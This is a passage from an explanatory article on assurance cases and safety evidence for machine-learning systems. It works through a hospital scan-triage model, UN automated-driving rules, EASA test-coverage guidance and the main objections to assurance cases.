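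Nobody could be 95% confident that the scan model is faultless, because its supplier declares that it misses some scans. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and put simpler guards around it, such as the checker and fallback described earlier. They concede that a guard that must perceive its surroundings, as in a driverless car, may need machine learning too.

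The hospital's four-hour rule for reading unflagged scans does not rely on the AI model, and staff can understand the rule completely. The 2% limit is also high enough to test directly. Near-complete understanding of a system matters most for claims such as one failure in a billion hours, where no feasible test could replace it.

### Indicators that show a claim to be false

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators to check an assurance case against what happens in operation. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and someone has to fix the system or the argument.

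One illegal pass is enough to disprove the claim that cars never pass a stopped school bus. If the claim is that they pass at most one in 1,000, the indicator must also include the number of stopped buses they encounter.

Some indicators give a warning before any harm occurs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a paper on indicators for automated driving to a UN working group. The paper's data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN vehicle documents. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision had an AUROC of 0.832. Short distances therefore tend to go with crashes, but a manufacturer still has to justify the threshold at which a claim about its cars becomes false.

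The hospital could get an early warning by tracking how many urgent scans come from each type of scanner. With the earlier miss rates of 1% on new machines and 10% on the old one, the overall rate passes 2% once the old machine supplies more than about 11% of the urgent scans. If the old machine's share jumps from 10% to 20%, it will supply about 40 of a month's 200 urgent scans instead of 20, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. The overall miss rate would then be 2.8%, which a monitor that counts misses would need about 41 weeks to detect, even with ground truth for every scan. The early warning is reliable only while the miss rate on each type of machine stays the same.

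### A short case for the scan model

The hospital's top claim could be "From January to June, version 3 of the model misses at most 2% of urgent scans of adults on the listed machines, averaged over those machines." An automatic check of age and scanner type supports the input bound. The rest of the claim depends on seven sub-claims, and process records alone can't establish any of them.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What goes wrong without it |
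|---|---|---|
| The 2% limit has one meaning | A written definition of "urgent", the period, the confidence level and the machines to average over | The hospital and the supplier can calculate different rates from the same scans |
| The model in use is the one the testers ran | A daily comparison of the running file's digital fingerprint with the tested file's | The test results may describe another model |
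| The tested version met the limit | At least 313 urgent scans, drawn at random from the hospital's own, with at most two misses | A smaller test supports only a looser limit; 50 clean scans support about 6% |
| The hospital will notice a rise in time | A trial of the monitor on past scans with extra misses added, to measure its delay | A month without an alarm may only mean that the monitor is slow |
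| The hospital's count of misses is right | Back-checks, in which outside radiologists re-read a random sample of unflagged scans | Misses that the hospital's own radiologists overlook never enter the rate |
| The count includes every scan | Logs that match the scanners' own totals and include scans the model failed to process | Failed scans drop out, and the miss rate looks too low |
| The test results still apply | A list of events that require a retest, such as a new model version, scanner software or definition of "urgent" | Staff rely on a result from a process that has since changed |

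The sub-claims are not equally important. If the fingerprint is wrong, the 313 test scans are no longer evidence about the model in use. If the monitor's delay is unknown, the test result still counts, but the hospital can't claim that the rate has stayed within the limit since the test.

Back-checks need a large sample. Suppose the model flags 100 of the 1,000 scans each week. At the declared limit, the other 900 contain an average of one missed urgent scan. If outside radiologists re-read 20% of the unflagged scans, the share that the Gujarat experiment used for its readings, they see 180 a week. To support the limit with 95% confidence, they would have to re-read 2,695 scans without finding an urgent one, which would take 15 weeks. Weighted sampling, as with the shop's grader, could give an answer sooner if the radiologists re-read more of the scans that the model almost flagged. The outside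 radiologists should not know what the first reader found.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do when a sub-claim fails. For example, if the fingerprint doesn't match, staff could ignore the flags and apply the four-hour rule to every scan until someone has tested the new file.

### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global rules for such systems. They consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members. A global technical regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

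Regulation No. 185 will take longer to enter into force than the month or so UN News expected for the rules. In a legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation doesn't automatically become national law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

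Under the draft that Sidley describes, a manufacturer needs a safety management system with regular internal and independent external audits. It must also make a safety case that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests, and it evaluates whether the simulations are credible. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, and investigate and report safety-relevant events. Each vehicle must store tamper-protected data about its automated driving.

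These requirements combine process records with evidence of the system's behaviour, and the duty to report continues after approval. But the draft sets no numerical performance limits. For example, it states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the rules with very different amounts of evidence. A guidance document submitted in November 2026 is meant to help authorities interpret the rules more consistently.

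Japan has since raised a problem similar to Bloomfield and Rushby's about some newer cars, in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that people can't see how such a model decides, reliably reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The working group is considering whether these systems need separate requirements.

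### Aviation's demand for complete coverage

In its guidance on learning assurance, EASA asks for "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set", with data that are sufficiently complete and representative. Data are complete if they include every relevant combination of conditions, and representative if each condition is as common in the data as the description of the domain prescribes. EASA doesn't specify how to measure either property.

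In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues propose a way to measure completeness. Engineers divide each parameter's range into intervals, and each combination of intervals forms a cell. They remove cells that are impossible or harmless, then require at least one test scenario in every remaining cell.

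Their example is a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. These give

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

The team fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells. It then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not meet in time. If they will be closest in τ seconds, and the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute (53.3 feet per second), a near collision is possible only from an altitude difference of at most

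100 + 53.3 × τ feet.

That is 420 feet six seconds before the closest point. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells. The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered 2,001 of those cells (2.6%). A large data set can therefore leave most of a domain untested. The method lists the empty cells, so engineers know which scenarios to run next.

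The claim of complete coverage depends on the reasons for leaving cells out, and some of the removed cells may matter. The altitude rule allows for a change in the aircraft's vertical speed, but the rule about aircraft moving apart assumes they will keep doing so. A faulty network could advise a descending pilot to climb towards the other aircraft, and tests of the remaining cells would not cover this. Ignoring the previous advice is also risky, because the collision-avoidance networks described earlier tended to repeat it.

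Stefani and colleagues say that a covered cell shows that someone tested there, not that the system behaved correctly. By the zero-failure formula, one correct answer in a cell supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 95%. To support a 1% limit in each cell, engineers would need 299 trials per cell without a failure, or about 23 million in all. That may be feasible in a simulator, but not with hospital patients. The method also needs parameters that engineers can put in order, so it can't handle a plain list of scanner types.

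For representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare how often each value should occur, P(x), with how often it occurs in the test data, Q(x). One of their measures is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, of the data in use from the test data is zero when the two distributions match. One proposed scale treats values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though these are not regulatory limits. For the scan model, suppose 20% of urgent scans in use come from the old machine but only 10% of those in the test data do. D is then 0.044, which counts as excellent, yet the expected miss rate is 1.9% in the test and 2.8% in use. A threshold for D therefore has to account for how much the model's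 error rate differs between conditions.

The UN rules have stronger requirements for manufacturers after release, while EASA's guidance is more exact about what the test data must cover. Neither specifies how much evidence is enough, so the applicant must still propose a number and the authority must judge whether it is sufficient.

### Objections to assurance cases

Critics argue that people who write a case to get a system approved will look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that many people had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had fatally undermined its safety case.

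The usual response is to have other people look for defeaters. This helps only if they have time, access and a reason to find them. A reviewer whom the supplier chooses and pays has the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat. The hospital could test its reviewers by planting an error in the case, such as test results from the wrong version of the system, and seeing whether they find it.

A second weakness is that a case can look convincing without anyone stating how likely it is to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective probability, so doubts about the sub-claims can be combined. The chance that any sub-claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts about each. With seven sub-claims and a 5% doubt about each, that chance could be as high as 35%. To keep it below 5%, the hospital would need to be about 99.3% sure of every sub-claim.

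Some of these probabilities can be based on test results, but others, such as the chance that the list of retest events is complete, are expert guesses. The sum is still useful because it shows which doubt is largest, and so where more evidence would help most. The sum doesn't include defeaters that nobody has thought of.

Assurance cases also go out of date, because a team may write one for approval and then not update it as the model, the scanners and the patients change. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes software that rebuilds the case whenever developers change a component. Each test result becomes a record of the property, the measurement, its value, the conditions and a fingerprint of the component. The software uses rules to combine these records into claims about the whole system, and blocks any release that doesn't meet the policy.

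This would catch a test report for the wrong version, but the rules can be wrong. In one of Zhao's examples, a system that answers questions from documents counts as "truthful" if its data are certified and it usually retrieves the right documents, even though the language model could still misstate what a document says. In another, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the pair gets the lower score, 0.6. If the scores are shares of correct answers, both models might be right on only 40% of inputs, so a vote that needs agreement could do worse than 0.6. The software would repeat such a mistake at every release.

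Zhao's records come from development, so a change in the hospital's patients would not alter the case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) goes further by using monitoring after release to revise the requirements and tests, and it makes updating the safety case part of managing changes. There are few working examples of this whole loop, from monitoring to an updated safety case. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that they rarely connect signals from running systems with development records, responsible people and evidence of compliance. Many of the studies describe designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic use. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

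The hospital could automate many of the updates to its assurance case. If a fingerprint doesn't match, the scanner is updated or the monitor raises an alarm, software could mark the affected sub-claim as unsupported and alert staff to stop relying on the flags. A radiologist would have to enter a new guideline on which findings are urgent by hand, because that change wouldn't show up in the scans or the logs.
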